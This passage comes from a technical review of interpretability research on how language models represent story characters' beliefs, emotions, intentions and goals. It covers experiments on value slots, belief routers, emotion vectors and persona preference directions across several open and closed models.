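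The visibility experiment swapped activations between a true-belief and a false-belief story, which changed the model's answer to the other state in the original story. The model could be tracking what the character noticed, but the rule about the word "not", which can solve stories like Noor's, would have the same effect. Under that rule, the last sentence could produce a signal for "use the first state" or "use the second state", which would travel to the question in the same way as a visibility ID. Many BigToM stories also have only one main character and an event that no one else causes, so there is no observed character whose ordering ID could be the payload.

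The final token held a pointer to the correct state in both sets of stories, but in substantially different directions. Part of the difference could come from the method, which chose directions separately from each dataset's activations. If the difference is real, the model does the same kind of computation in both sets without using one general representation for it. Prakash and colleagues call their BigToM results preliminary, partly because the stories didn't allow them to repeat every experiment.

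### Seeing one painter and not the other

Steele and colleagues tested models on stories in which an object is in one state and then another. In one story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is blue, which is false if Ben painted it last. They varied the order of the painters separately from whom Carol saw, so a model could not succeed just by repeating the last colour.

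Changing the text so that Carol saw the other painter switched Qwen2.5-7B's answer to that painter's colour in 99% of 200 cases, and Mistral-7B's in 99.5%. When the text stated a character's belief outright, the models' answers hardly depended on what the character saw.

Smaller models relied more on order. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went first or last.

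This is stronger behavioural evidence than CausalToM provides, because the model has to choose between two colours for the same cup. But it could still do so by finding the name after "sees" and returning the colour bound to that painter, without working out when Carol was present or what she would have thought before. Steele and colleagues changed only the text in this experiment, and they note that they have not located the step from seeing to believing inside the model. They also say they would need to test queries and keys before identifying their findings with the pointer in the lookback account.

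### When several events compete

This kind of retrieval can go wrong in longer stories. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many questions such as "What does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks?" are easier than they look. If all the characters watched the same event together, one fact answers the question, however many names it contains. The paper's stories therefore use a different event to settle each level. What Amy thinks might depend on one event, and what she thinks Ben thinks on an earlier one.

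When four leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, answered without reasoning first, they averaged 73.5% on questions about one character's belief and 20.0% on questions about beliefs nested four levels deep, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan believes. With reasoning switched on, they averaged about 60% on the four-level questions. Twenty people who couldn't reread the stories answered 6.7% of the four-level questions correctly.

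You et al. then ran Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B without reasoning, blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story at a time, and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. For correct answers, blocking attention to the paragraph that settled the whole question lowered the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 16.7 in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen. A drop of 12 makes an answer about 160,000 times less likely. Blocking attention to a paragraph that settled only a shorter version of the question lowered it by 0.5 or less.

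For many wrong answers, the model had retrieved a belief from the story that correctly answered a shorter version of the question. The paragraph that settled the shorter version usually had the largest effect on these answers (81% of the time in Gemma and 90% in Qwen), and the paragraph that settled the full question had almost no effect.

The models also seemed to gather the characters' names directly at the final token. When You and colleagues changed one of the three names in a question and traced the effect, information about that character went from the name to the final token without passing through the other names. This resembles the binding lookback, which brings the character and container pointers together at the end, but the experiment didn't test for ordering IDs or rule out nested representations along the way.

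Choosing the right event seems to be a large part of the difficulty. You et al. had the models first write a record of each event, including who saw it and who knew that they had seen it, and then used an ordinary program to find the record that answered the question. On the questions with no shortcut, accuracy rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen. The remaining errors came largely from the records. The selected record depended on the paragraph that settled the question for 89% of the questions answered correctly, but for only 13% to 26% of those answered wrongly.

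## How a character's belief is kept apart from reality

The text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" gives one cup two colours. A model has to answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup itself. Steele and colleagues compared two ways it could do this. It could store each colour with a tag, such as "blue, according to Anna", or it could store both colours in the same way and read out one depending on the question. Their interventions mostly favour the second explanation, in which both colours are held in a common store, the "value slot", and a separate subspace at the question, the "router", selects between them.

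The text ended in one of three ways, "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is", and the order of the two colours varied. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, tended to repeat the last colour mentioned. A few worked examples with different wording corrected this. When asked about Anna's belief, the models then gave the colour she believed the cup to be 82% to 100% of the time, and the true colour at most 3% of the time. When the text ended with just "The cup is", they usually gave the true colour.

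### One slot for stated and inferred beliefs

The sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" states a belief. In the story where Anna and Ben each paint the cup and Carol sees only Anna do it, the model has to infer Carol's belief. To test whether the model represents both kinds of belief in the same place, Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to change the model's answers about stated beliefs and another to change its answers about inferred ones, then tried each subspace on the other kind. They measured transfer, the share of its usual effect that a subspace keeps on a different kind of question. A random subspace scores 0.

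In base models, transfer between the subspaces for stated and inferred beliefs ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. Each subspace had eight directions, of which about three overlapped, and those were only partly aligned. The representations of stated and inferred beliefs are therefore partly shared and partly distinct. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for inferred beliefs transferred well to stated ones (0.89), but transfer in the other direction was only 0.47. Steele and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning enlarged the part specific to inference, but OLMo-2-7B-Instruct didn't show this imbalance.

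Changing whom Carol saw almost always changed her inferred belief, whereas a stated belief hardly depended on what the character saw. Steele and colleagues conclude that a belief stated in the text fills the slot directly, while an inferred belief reaches it through a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues found. Steele's group hasn't traced that lookback inside its own models.

A story can also state a character's belief and then describe an event that could change it. Steele and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on texts that state what colour a character believes an object is and then have someone repaint it, with 80 texts per condition. When the character saw the repainting, the model switched to the new colour 91% of the time. When the character didn't see it, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time. If the text repeated the stated belief after the repainting, the model always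 went back to it. So the model was not just repeating the last colour mentioned, or always preferring what the character had seen.

### The slot doesn't mark whose colour it holds

Steele and colleagues found that a subspace trained on answers about Anna's belief had nearly its full effect on answers about reality, and vice versa. If the slot held "blue, according to Anna", the effect should have been small.

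| Model | Accuracy on the belief | Accuracy on reality | Transfer between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

A random subspace scored about 0.03. The result was similar at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network, and with materials instead of colours.

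In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour word's activation perfectly distinguished colours in the sentence about Anna from colours in the sentence about reality. This is unsurprising, since the words just before the colour differ. But the subspace that supplies the answer doesn't carry this distinction, so here too a probe can detect information that the tested part of the model's computation doesn't use.

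The paper is unclear about where these swaps were made. The results refer to the token that holds the value, while the methods describe a swap at the token where the answer is due. If the methods are right, the subspace might hold only the colour that the model is about to output, which would naturally be the same for both questions. The effect at a quarter of the network's depth is evidence against this, because in Llama-3-70B-Instruct the answer reached the final token only after layer 56 of 80. But the finding that belief and reality share a slot would be more informative if the swaps were at the colour words in the story.

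### A router that selects and doesn't insert

Since the slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality, something else has to. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the question. Suppose the model has read about Anna's cup and the question is "The cup is", to which it would normally answer "red". They take a different text, such as "Ben believes the hat is green", and copy a small subspace of its activation into the last token of the question about the cup. The result depends on what that subspace carries:

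| What the copied part carries | Answer about the cup |
|---|---|
| The colour from the other text | green |
| A selection of the believed value | blue |
| Nothing the model uses here | red |

The answer always changed to "blue", never to the other text's colour. The reverse also worked, as copying from a text about reality made the model answer "red" when asked what Anna thinks. As in the experiment where Prakash and colleagues got the answer "beer", neither text would have produced the new answer on its own. The results were the same in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, with 90 test items for each.

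The experiments suggest that models use separate routers for belief and reality, rather than one switch with two settings. Using one router for the other kind of question recovered at most 28% of the effect, just under the 30% limit that Steele and colleagues had set before running Mistral and OLMo-2. In those two models it recovered almost nothing. The two routers' subspaces were also nearly orthogonal.

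Makelov and colleagues showed that a trained swap can work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues therefore also removed each router from an ordinary run, without bringing in anything from another text.

| Model | Question about | Accuracy before | After removing the matching router |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Anna's belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 1.000 | 0.022 |
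| Qwen2.5-7B | Anna's belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Accuracy fell far below chance because the answers moved towards the other colour. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace had little effect. Together, these results are the best evidence that the models rely on the routers, though Qwen2.5-7B wasn't very accurate to begin with. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on sentences with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't specific to one verb.

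One control failed in Qwen, where copying the belief router into a question that was already about a belief should have changed nothing but partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to activations slightly unlike those the model normally produces at such questions, which is the problem Grant and colleagues described. In Mistral the control was uninformative, because the router did hardly better than a random subspace (0.667 against 0.633).

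The texts are also simple, with a few templates, short names and a small set of colours. At 7 billion parameters, only one of five samples of these texts was reliable enough to use, compared with all five at 14 billion. The interventions cover only models of these two sizes. Steele and colleagues also note that they located the slot and the routers only within a broad range of layers, not in particular attention heads.

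### When a belief contradicts what the model knows

The cup story states what is true, but a character's belief can also contradict something the model learned in training. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using a system of AI agents that plans and runs interpretability experiments. In one text, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model should complete "James thinks the final is held in" with "Los Angeles", and "In reality, the final is held in" with "New Jersey".

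The system ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B by their importance for each question, then switched off the top ones.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on the belief | Accuracy on reality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| One head in layer 4 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Each ability can thus fail without the other, as with the two routers. But in this task a model can use a shortcut that isn't possible in the cup story. Los Angeles is the only city in the text, so the model can answer the question about James by copying it. The head in layer 4 may do this copying, and the later heads may replace the copied city with the one the model learned in training. That would explain why accuracy on the belief rose to 1.00 without the later heads. However, switching off the layer-4 head hardly affected the model's predictions on ordinary text, and if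 the head did a lot of general copying, switching it off would probably have made them worse.

During training, Pythia-1B learned to report the stated belief by step 2,000 and took longer to learn to answer questions about reality. In larger models, Wang and colleagues still found a single head for the belief, but answering about reality involved more heads, up to 25 in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B.

Closed models had the opposite difficulty on a multiple-choice version. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question about reality correctly, but they were right about the stated belief only 49% and 69% of the time, respectively. These models do much better on ordinary false-belief stories, where the objects and places are arbitrary and nothing the models learned in training conflicts with the character's belief.

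### The jump between 3 and 7 billion parameters

Steele and colleagues chose models with at least 7 billion parameters because smaller ones couldn't reliably tell what Carol believed. Of the three models they tested with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards the last colour, Pythia-2.8b depended on it almost completely, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Three 7-billion-parameter models from different families solved the task whichever painter went first. Qwen was the only family in which they compared both sizes.

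Part of this jump comes from how the researchers prompted the models. With four worked examples, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 87% on the stories about Carol, regardless of sentence order. On the story about Anna's cup, similar examples raised the base 7-billion-parameter model to 95%, but the smaller model learned a strategy based on sentence order. The smaller model could therefore work out what someone had seen, but it couldn't keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact.

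### What Anna thinks Ben thinks

Steele and colleagues tested second-order beliefs with a text in which Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows that it is actually red. The model must complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" with "blue". Base models with up to 32 billion parameters failed, usually answering "red". Instruction tuning helped greatly, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.09 to 0.94. But the base models could do the task if the prompt led them through two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks he believes. With this prompt, the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.99 and 1.00.

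Steele and colleagues describe the base models' error as a pull towards reality. But Anna herself also believes the cup is red, so the models may instead have answered as if the question were "Anna thinks the cup is".

A repeat of the test used a story in which someone moves an object. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did well again (0.97), but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.88 to between 0.57 and 0.65, because it mostly chose a place based on where that place appeared in the text.

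In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Ben's belief (first-order) and Anna's belief about Ben's belief (second-order) used the same value slot. The subspace trained on first-order beliefs had 90% of its usual effect on second-order ones, and the subspace trained on second-order beliefs had its full effect on first-order ones. But the two kinds of belief had separate routers. In the base Qwen2.5-14B, neither router affected questions about the other kind of belief.

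The evidence for a shared slot is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because in the text about Ben and Anna, "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" has the same answer as "Ben thinks the cup is". A model could ignore Anna and still be right, and its first- and second-order answers would naturally use the same subspace. Published tests have this problem too, as You and colleagues found. In Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, two thirds of the second-order questions had the same answer as a simpler question about one character or about the object's true location. For the experiment on the routers, Steele and colleagues used texts with three colours, so that the nested belief differed from the first-order one. This is a better test, but the experiment worked in only one model.

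### Paintings, dreams and the past

A cup can be green in someone's belief, in a painting, in a dream or in the past without being green in reality. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces. In his account, they are all created by the same operation, in which a phrase such as "in the painting" or "Anna believes" opens a space and what follows holds inside it. Formal semantics, which analyses meaning with logic, distinguishes these contexts because they allow different inferences. For example, Anna can believe that the cup is blue without believing that Ben's birthday present is blue, even if the cup is his present.

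Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, asked which of these views better describes language models. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B on nine contexts: a painting, a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility and reported speech. For example, the models read that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, followed by the neutral phrase "Consider the cup". Probes could read both colours from Qwen's activation at that phrase, the real one with 96% accuracy and the alternative with 94%.

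To test whether the contexts share a mechanism, they trained a subspace to switch the answer to one context's value and then used it on the others. A random subspace sometimes switches the answer too, so they corrected for this:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{cross} - \text{random}}{\text{own} - \text{random}}$$

Here "own" is how often the subspace switches the answer in the context it was trained on, "cross" is how often it does so in other contexts, and "random" is the rate for a random subspace of the same size. The threshold for a shared mechanism was set in advance at a score of 0.7. The average scores were 0.89 for Pythia, 0.73 for Qwen and 0.71 for Falcon3, so Qwen and Falcon3 only just passed. A subspace trained on the past also worked for the future, which wasn't among the nine contexts.

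Belief did not stand out among these contexts. Similar contexts did group together, such as the past with yesterday and a painting with a film, but belief was no further from hypotheticals than contexts in different groups usually were from each other. Subspaces trained on the painting transferred somewhat less well than the others. The groups contained only two or three contexts each, and none of the texts tested inferences like the one about Ben's present. The comparison therefore covers only how the models select a value, and a model might still treat beliefs differently when it reasons with them.

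A model of this kind processes "Anna believes" much as it processes "in the painting". The belief router may therefore mark a value as separate from reality without representing Anna as having a mind. If so, a model could pass a false-belief test with the same mechanism it needs for descriptions of pictures.

Another experiment, by Steele and colleagues, limits what we can conclude from swapping a value. They gave the models a rule for sorting objects: blue and green ones go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on a subspace trained to change the reported colour always succeeded, but the object still went to the same person. Intervening on another subspace, trained to change the recipient, always changed who got the object but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed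 the recipient 49% of the time. The texts contained no beliefs, but the results show that changing what a model says about a fact needn't change what it infers from that fact.

### Two people with different beliefs about one cup

A text could say that a cup is red, but Anna believes it is blue and Ben believes it is green. A single belief router would rule out red, but it couldn't choose between blue and green. To select the right person's belief, the model might have a separate router for each character, or combine one belief router with the marks that bind each colour to a name.

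None of Steele and colleagues' experiments on routers tests two characters in this way. Their texts about beliefs compare one believer with reality. Items in the released test set, *mental spaces*, compare reality with one other context, such as a painting in which a girl who is really green is blue. In the story of Carol and the painters, the question is only about Carol. The second-order text gives Ben and Anna different beliefs, but Anna's matches reality. In the stories Prakash and colleagues used, each character acts on a different object, so their beliefs don't compete.

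The behavioural tests by You and colleagues come closest to the missing case. Their stories include people who leave, arrive late, are deceived or misread what they see, so characters can end up with different beliefs about the same thing. When Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answered second-order questions wrongly, they usually gave the belief of the last person named. For example, when asked what Amy thinks Ben believes, they would give Ben's actual belief. You and colleagues traced these errors to paragraphs of the story but didn't look for routers.

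Steele and colleagues gave models texts in which a character used to believe one thing about a cup and now believes another. In the one Qwen model where they measured this, the past and present beliefs shared a value slot, with transfer of about 0.90. In both Qwen and OLMo-2 models, the two beliefs had separate routers that didn't affect each other. Beliefs can therefore have more than one router. These results are the closest evidence from inside a model on whether two different characters' beliefs have separate routers, which remains an open question. Steele and colleagues say they don't know whether the routers for any two non-actual contexts, such as a painting and a dream, are separate.

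Finding separate routers for Anna and Ben wouldn't settle the question either. Steele and colleagues acknowledge, for past and present beliefs, that a search trained to tell two contexts apart will isolate whatever distinguishes them. A search trained to switch between Anna and Ben could therefore find only their ordering IDs. A more informative test would apply the subspace found for Anna to a new story that mentions another character before her. If the subspace selected the other character's belief, it would be following order of mention. If it still selected Anna's, it would be tied to her name, and researchers could test whether it also selects her other beliefs.

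## Goals, intentions and emotions: what is represented and whose it is

Beliefs are only one part of a character's mind. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) lists seven kinds of mental state, including beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions, and describes beliefs as the most studied. In the keys story, Anna also wants to drive home, probably intends to fetch her keys, and will likely be frustrated when she finds the drawer empty.

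Researchers have found signs that models represent goals, intentions and emotions. But a direction for "frustrated" could mean that Anna is frustrated, that whoever the sentence is about is frustrated, or just that the scene is frustrating, and only the first would be about a particular character.

### Emotion vectors

Emotions have received the most detailed study. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model whose activations they could record because they work at Anthropic, its maker. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the network, starting at the 50th token of each story,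 by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for emotion $e$ is a difference of averages:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation over the stories about $e$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all emotions. To reduce influences unrelated to emotion, they also removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in neutral texts.

The vectors respond to emotions that a text only implies. When a user writes that someone is breaking into their flat and their phone is almost dead, the "afraid" vector activates even though the message contains no word for fear. The vectors also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the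 "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

### An emotion at a token

Several of their tests examine whose emotion a vector represents. In one, the user's feelings differ from those expected in the reply, as when someone tells the assistant that AI makes them nervous. The vectors' readings at the end of the user's message hardly correlated with those at the colon just before the reply (r = 0.11). The readings at the colon predicted the emotions in the reply much better (r = 0.87) than the readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The same vectors therefore represent the user's emotion at one token and the assistant's a few tokens later.

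An emotion vector can also be active when nobody in the text has the emotion. In two versions of a prompt, a user says they feel great because Tylenol has taken away their pain. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a closer link to particular people in 16 texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both again. When a text mentioned the calm person again, the "calm" vector was weak in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the other person's emotion stayed low. They conclude that emotions are bound to people and retrieved when the text refers to them. We would expect a bound attribute to behave this way, and the pattern resembles the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found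 for characters' beliefs. But this evidence comes only from reading the vectors, and a stronger test would be to swap the two people's binding marks and check whether their emotions swapped too.

A model can retrieve a character's emotion at each mention without keeping a lasting record of it. To look for such a record, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to recognise a speaker's emotion in dialogues where the speaker doesn't always show it. Each dialogue came with a description of the character's emotional state. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so chance accuracy was 6.7%.

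| Dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The speaker expresses the emotion | 71% |
| The speaker hides it | 76% |
| The speaker talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| The speaker is writing a story | 76% |
| The speaker discusses other people | 83% |

These scores look like evidence of a lasting emotional state, but the probe did worst on neutral topics, where the conversation gives the least indication of the emotion. It failed more clearly on ordinary documents, where its readings were very low overall and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. They suggest that a lasting state, if one exists, may have a form that a linear probe can't read, or may be implicit in the keys and values at earlier tokens, from which attention can recover it when needed.

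### The present speaker and the other speaker

A model following a conversation has to keep track of at least two speakers' emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues studied this with dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion at random. They computed four vectors for every emotion, two for when the human has it and two for when the assistant does. They computed one vector in each pair on the human's words and the other on the assistant's. They then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

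The vector for the human's anger while the human spoke was very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger while the assistant spoke. The two vectors for whoever wasn't speaking were also very similar, but they were almost at right angles to the vectors for the current speaker. In a conversation between an angry Ben and a calm Anna, Ben's anger would thus be represented along the current-speaker direction while he talks and along the other-speaker direction while Anna replies.

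To test whether the human and assistant roles matter, the researchers replaced the names with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and presented the dialogues either as plain transcripts or as a story told by the assistant. The resulting vectors were very similar to those from the original dialogues, so the model seems to reuse the same two sets of directions for any pair of speakers. The vectors originally derived from third-person stories were closer to the set for the present speaker than to the set for the other speaker.

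The slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found for character traits followed the text's order too, and didn't belong to particular characters. Neither arrangement is enough to identify which character has an emotion or trait, so the model also needs the names or binding marks in the text. The dialogues had only two speakers, and with a third, "the other speaker" could be either of two people.

According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the other-speaker vectors seem to contain some information about how the current speaker might react, as well as about the other speaker. If Ben is angry, the vector for his anger during Anna's turn could partly reflect her response to it. It would then be wrong to treat the vector as only a fact about Ben stored for later use.

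### Do other models have emotion vectors?

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same numbers of emotions, topics and stories. In nine of 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the intended emotion's vector had the strongest activation. Activations also changed in the expected direction in 19 of 24 tests that varied a number such as a drug dose. For 139 of the 171 emotions, the vector's activation on the description of an activity correlated at least moderately with how much the model preferred that activity.

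In Claude, steering with an emotion that went with preferred activities made the model like an activity more. In Llama it did the opposite (r = −0.96 across 35 emotions). Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's preference for unsafe activities falling sharply under positive steering. But the effects were tiny, at most about five rating points compared with up to about 300 in Claude. Llama's ratings covered a range only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, which can't account for the difference. Hong also steered a single layer, while the original study steered several. The reproduction therefore supports the claim that emotion vectors exist in a smaller model much better than it supports any claim about what they cause. It doesn't include the original study's experiments on speakers.

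van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked at how the vectors relate to one another in two other open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main direction along which the vectors vary corresponded to whether people rate the emotion as pleasant or unpleasant. The correlations were 0.76 and 0.83 in the two models, close to the 0.81 in Claude. This shows that models arrange emotions much as people do, but it doesn't show how a model connects an emotion to a character.

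A model can also follow the mood of a whole story. For Goodfire's post *The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks*, researchers prompted a model after every sentence to rate six emotions in the story so far. The ratings shifted as the plot developed, and the researchers found similar shifts in the model's activations. Such ratings give the story one emotional state at a time, so they can't record that Mufasa's death in *The Lion King* is a disaster for Simba and a triumph for Scar.

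### What the writer of a message wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied intention in the sense of what someone is trying to achieve by sending a message. Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects the sender had made, such as a birdhouse. The messages in each pair end with exactly the same words, and only an earlier clause shows whether the sender wants praise or criticism. In one message, the sender says they are proud of the object, and in the other, that they would rather hear about its flaws now.

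Kwon trained linear probes to detect the sender's intention from the activation just before the model's reply, and tested each of eight pairs of phrasings on a probe trained without that pair. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time, so the probe wasn't just recognising vocabulary. Probes also reached 100% in five other models from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Llama families. Accuracy was 99% in the base versions of two of the models, which suggests that these models learn to represent the sender's intention before instruction tuning.

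The result was weaker when the sender only implied the intention. For example, a sender whose object is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, while one who is putting it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. Probes identified the intention 87% to 95% of the time, but counting words was now right 65% of the time. Birthdays also sound warmer than portfolios, so the probes could have been detecting warmth instead of intention. To test this, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intention. Probes trained on the warm messages were right 63% to 83% of the time on the neutral ones. This is above chance, but the drop shows that the model's representation of the intention depends partly on the rest of the message.

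The models didn't always act on the intention. Qwen2.5-3B respected a wish for recognition in only 65% of its replies and gave unrequested feedback in the rest. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B had similar scores, while the other three respected the wish 82% to 93% of the time.

Steering could improve the models' scores. Adding a direction from a trained classifier at layer 30 of the smallest Qwen model raised its score from 65% to 98%. The more usual method, adding the average difference between the two kinds of message at layer 24, didn't work. Kwon changed both the method and the layer, so it is unclear which mattered. At the strength needed for the full improvement, steering could also override an explicit request for criticism. The direction may therefore impose one intention on the reply instead of helping the model use what it has inferred about the sender.

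The messages in Kwon's experiments each have one sender and one wish, so they don't test whether the model links a wish to the right person. If someone writes, "My sister wants honest criticism of her birdhouse, but I only want you to be happy about mine," a probe for "wants praise" would have to detect that wish for the writer and not for the sister. A message's sender also differs from a story character because the model has to reply to the sender.

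### What a character wants

There is much less evidence on characters' goals. A short search (two queries to a preprint archive and one to the web) turned up no study that probed or changed a model's representation of a story character's goal, though such studies may exist. The closest evidence comes from conversations in which each speaker wants something.

Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Words*, used dialogues that people had written while negotiating. In some, two campers with different priorities divide food, water and firewood. In others, a buyer and a seller, each with a price in mind, bargain over second-hand goods. The researchers tried to recover these priorities and prices from the activations of Llama 3 models, using either a linear probe on the dialogue's last token or a trained decoder, a second model that receives the activations from the whole dialogue and answers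 questions about them. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model at its middle layer.

| What the researchers tried to recover | Linear probe | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| First camper's priorities | 10% | 62% |
| Second camper's priorities | 23% | 70% |
| Both campers' priorities | 2% | 46% |
| Seller's price (1 is perfect) | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Buyer's price (1 is perfect) | 0.40 | 0.91 |

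The decoder did far better and could tell the two speakers' wishes apart. But it received activations for every word and was trained to find the answers, so it could have worked out what each speaker wanted from those activations even if the original model had not. The results on prices are also less impressive than they look, because bargainers often mention the price they want. The linear probe, which can compute little itself, found almost nothing about the campers. Their priorities may therefore be spread over many tokens rather than summarized at the end of the dialogue.

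Jafari and colleagues also altered the activations so that the decoder would give the right answer about a speaker's belief, desire or intention, for example that the speaker badly needs water. The altered model then wrote the next line of the dialogue. Other language models judged its line closer than the ordinary model's to what the person had really written 63% to 67% of the time across the two model sizes. This is some evidence that such changes can affect what the model writes, but they always moved the model towards the truth about the conversation. Giving one camper a false desire and checking that the other camper's desire stayed the same would show more clearly that the change affected one person's goal.

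Li and colleagues, who questioned a second copy of a model about the first copy's activations, also asked it about negotiators' desires and intentions. When asked directly, Llama-3-8B-Instruct named the two speakers' desires correctly 40% and 45% of the time. The second copy scored 41% and 37% using activations from layer 2, so this method did no better overall than asking the model. Scores for intentions were lower, at about 15%.

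Li and colleagues also report that for a speaker trying to persuade someone, belief was easiest to recover at layer 2, desire at layer 4 and intention at layer 6. They compare this to the order in which people develop these concepts. The results don't support that comparison, because each peak was only about one percentage point above the next-best layer, and for the person being persuaded, all three scores were highest at layer 0.

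### A direction for what a persona prefers

Researchers have also studied the preferences a model shows when it plays a character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B repeatedly chose which of two tasks to do, first as its usual helpful assistant. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much it favoured each task, then trained a linear probe to predict this from the model's activations. They call the probe's direction the preference vector.

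They then prompted the model to play other personas and applied the same probe. An "evil" persona's preferences ran slightly against the assistant's (r = −0.15), so the predictions of a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have correlated negatively with the evil persona's choices. The correlation was instead positive (r = 0.24). It is weak, but its sign suggests that the direction partly represents the current persona's preferences. The probe also rated harmless replies above harmful ones when the model gave them as the assistant, and harmful replies above harmless ones when it gave them as the evil persona.

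Steering supported this reading. Adding the vector at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other made the model choose the first task about 95% of the time, averaged over six personas. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 5%. On open-ended prompts, steering with the same vector could make the evil persona more evil.

The preference vector resembles the present-speaker emotion vectors because both describe whichever character is active rather than a fixed one. This may not be true of models in general. Steering of this kind failed on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and a probe trained on that model's assistant didn't transfer to a version of the model trained to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model might represent several personas' preferences in a shared subspace, while a larger one keeps them separate.

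These personas speak in the first person and make their own choices. A story may also contain a character the model only describes, such as Anna, and a vector for the current persona's likes may not represent hers. Other research studies the model's own goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with analysis of activations while a model moves through a grid towards a target. Reaching the target is the model's own task, so the results don't show how it would represent a goal it reads about.

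### Agents in generated stories

A broader question is whether models have parts that help them write about people who act at all. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) approached it in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* through "narrativity", which they define as the average of three scores from 1 to 5. The scores measure agency (the prominence of people who act and experience events), how clearly the text orders its events, and how vividly it builds a world.

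The study used features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Using 13,530 short texts, the study selected features whose activity rose with narrativity, then assigned each one to agency, events or world, depending on which score it followed most closely.

Each group of features was removed while Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote stories, to find out what the features do. Other language models scored the stories. The table gives the average change in each score.

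| Model and features removed | Agency | Events | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, agency features | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 |
| Gemma, event features | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 |
| Gemma, world features | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 |
| Llama, agency features | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
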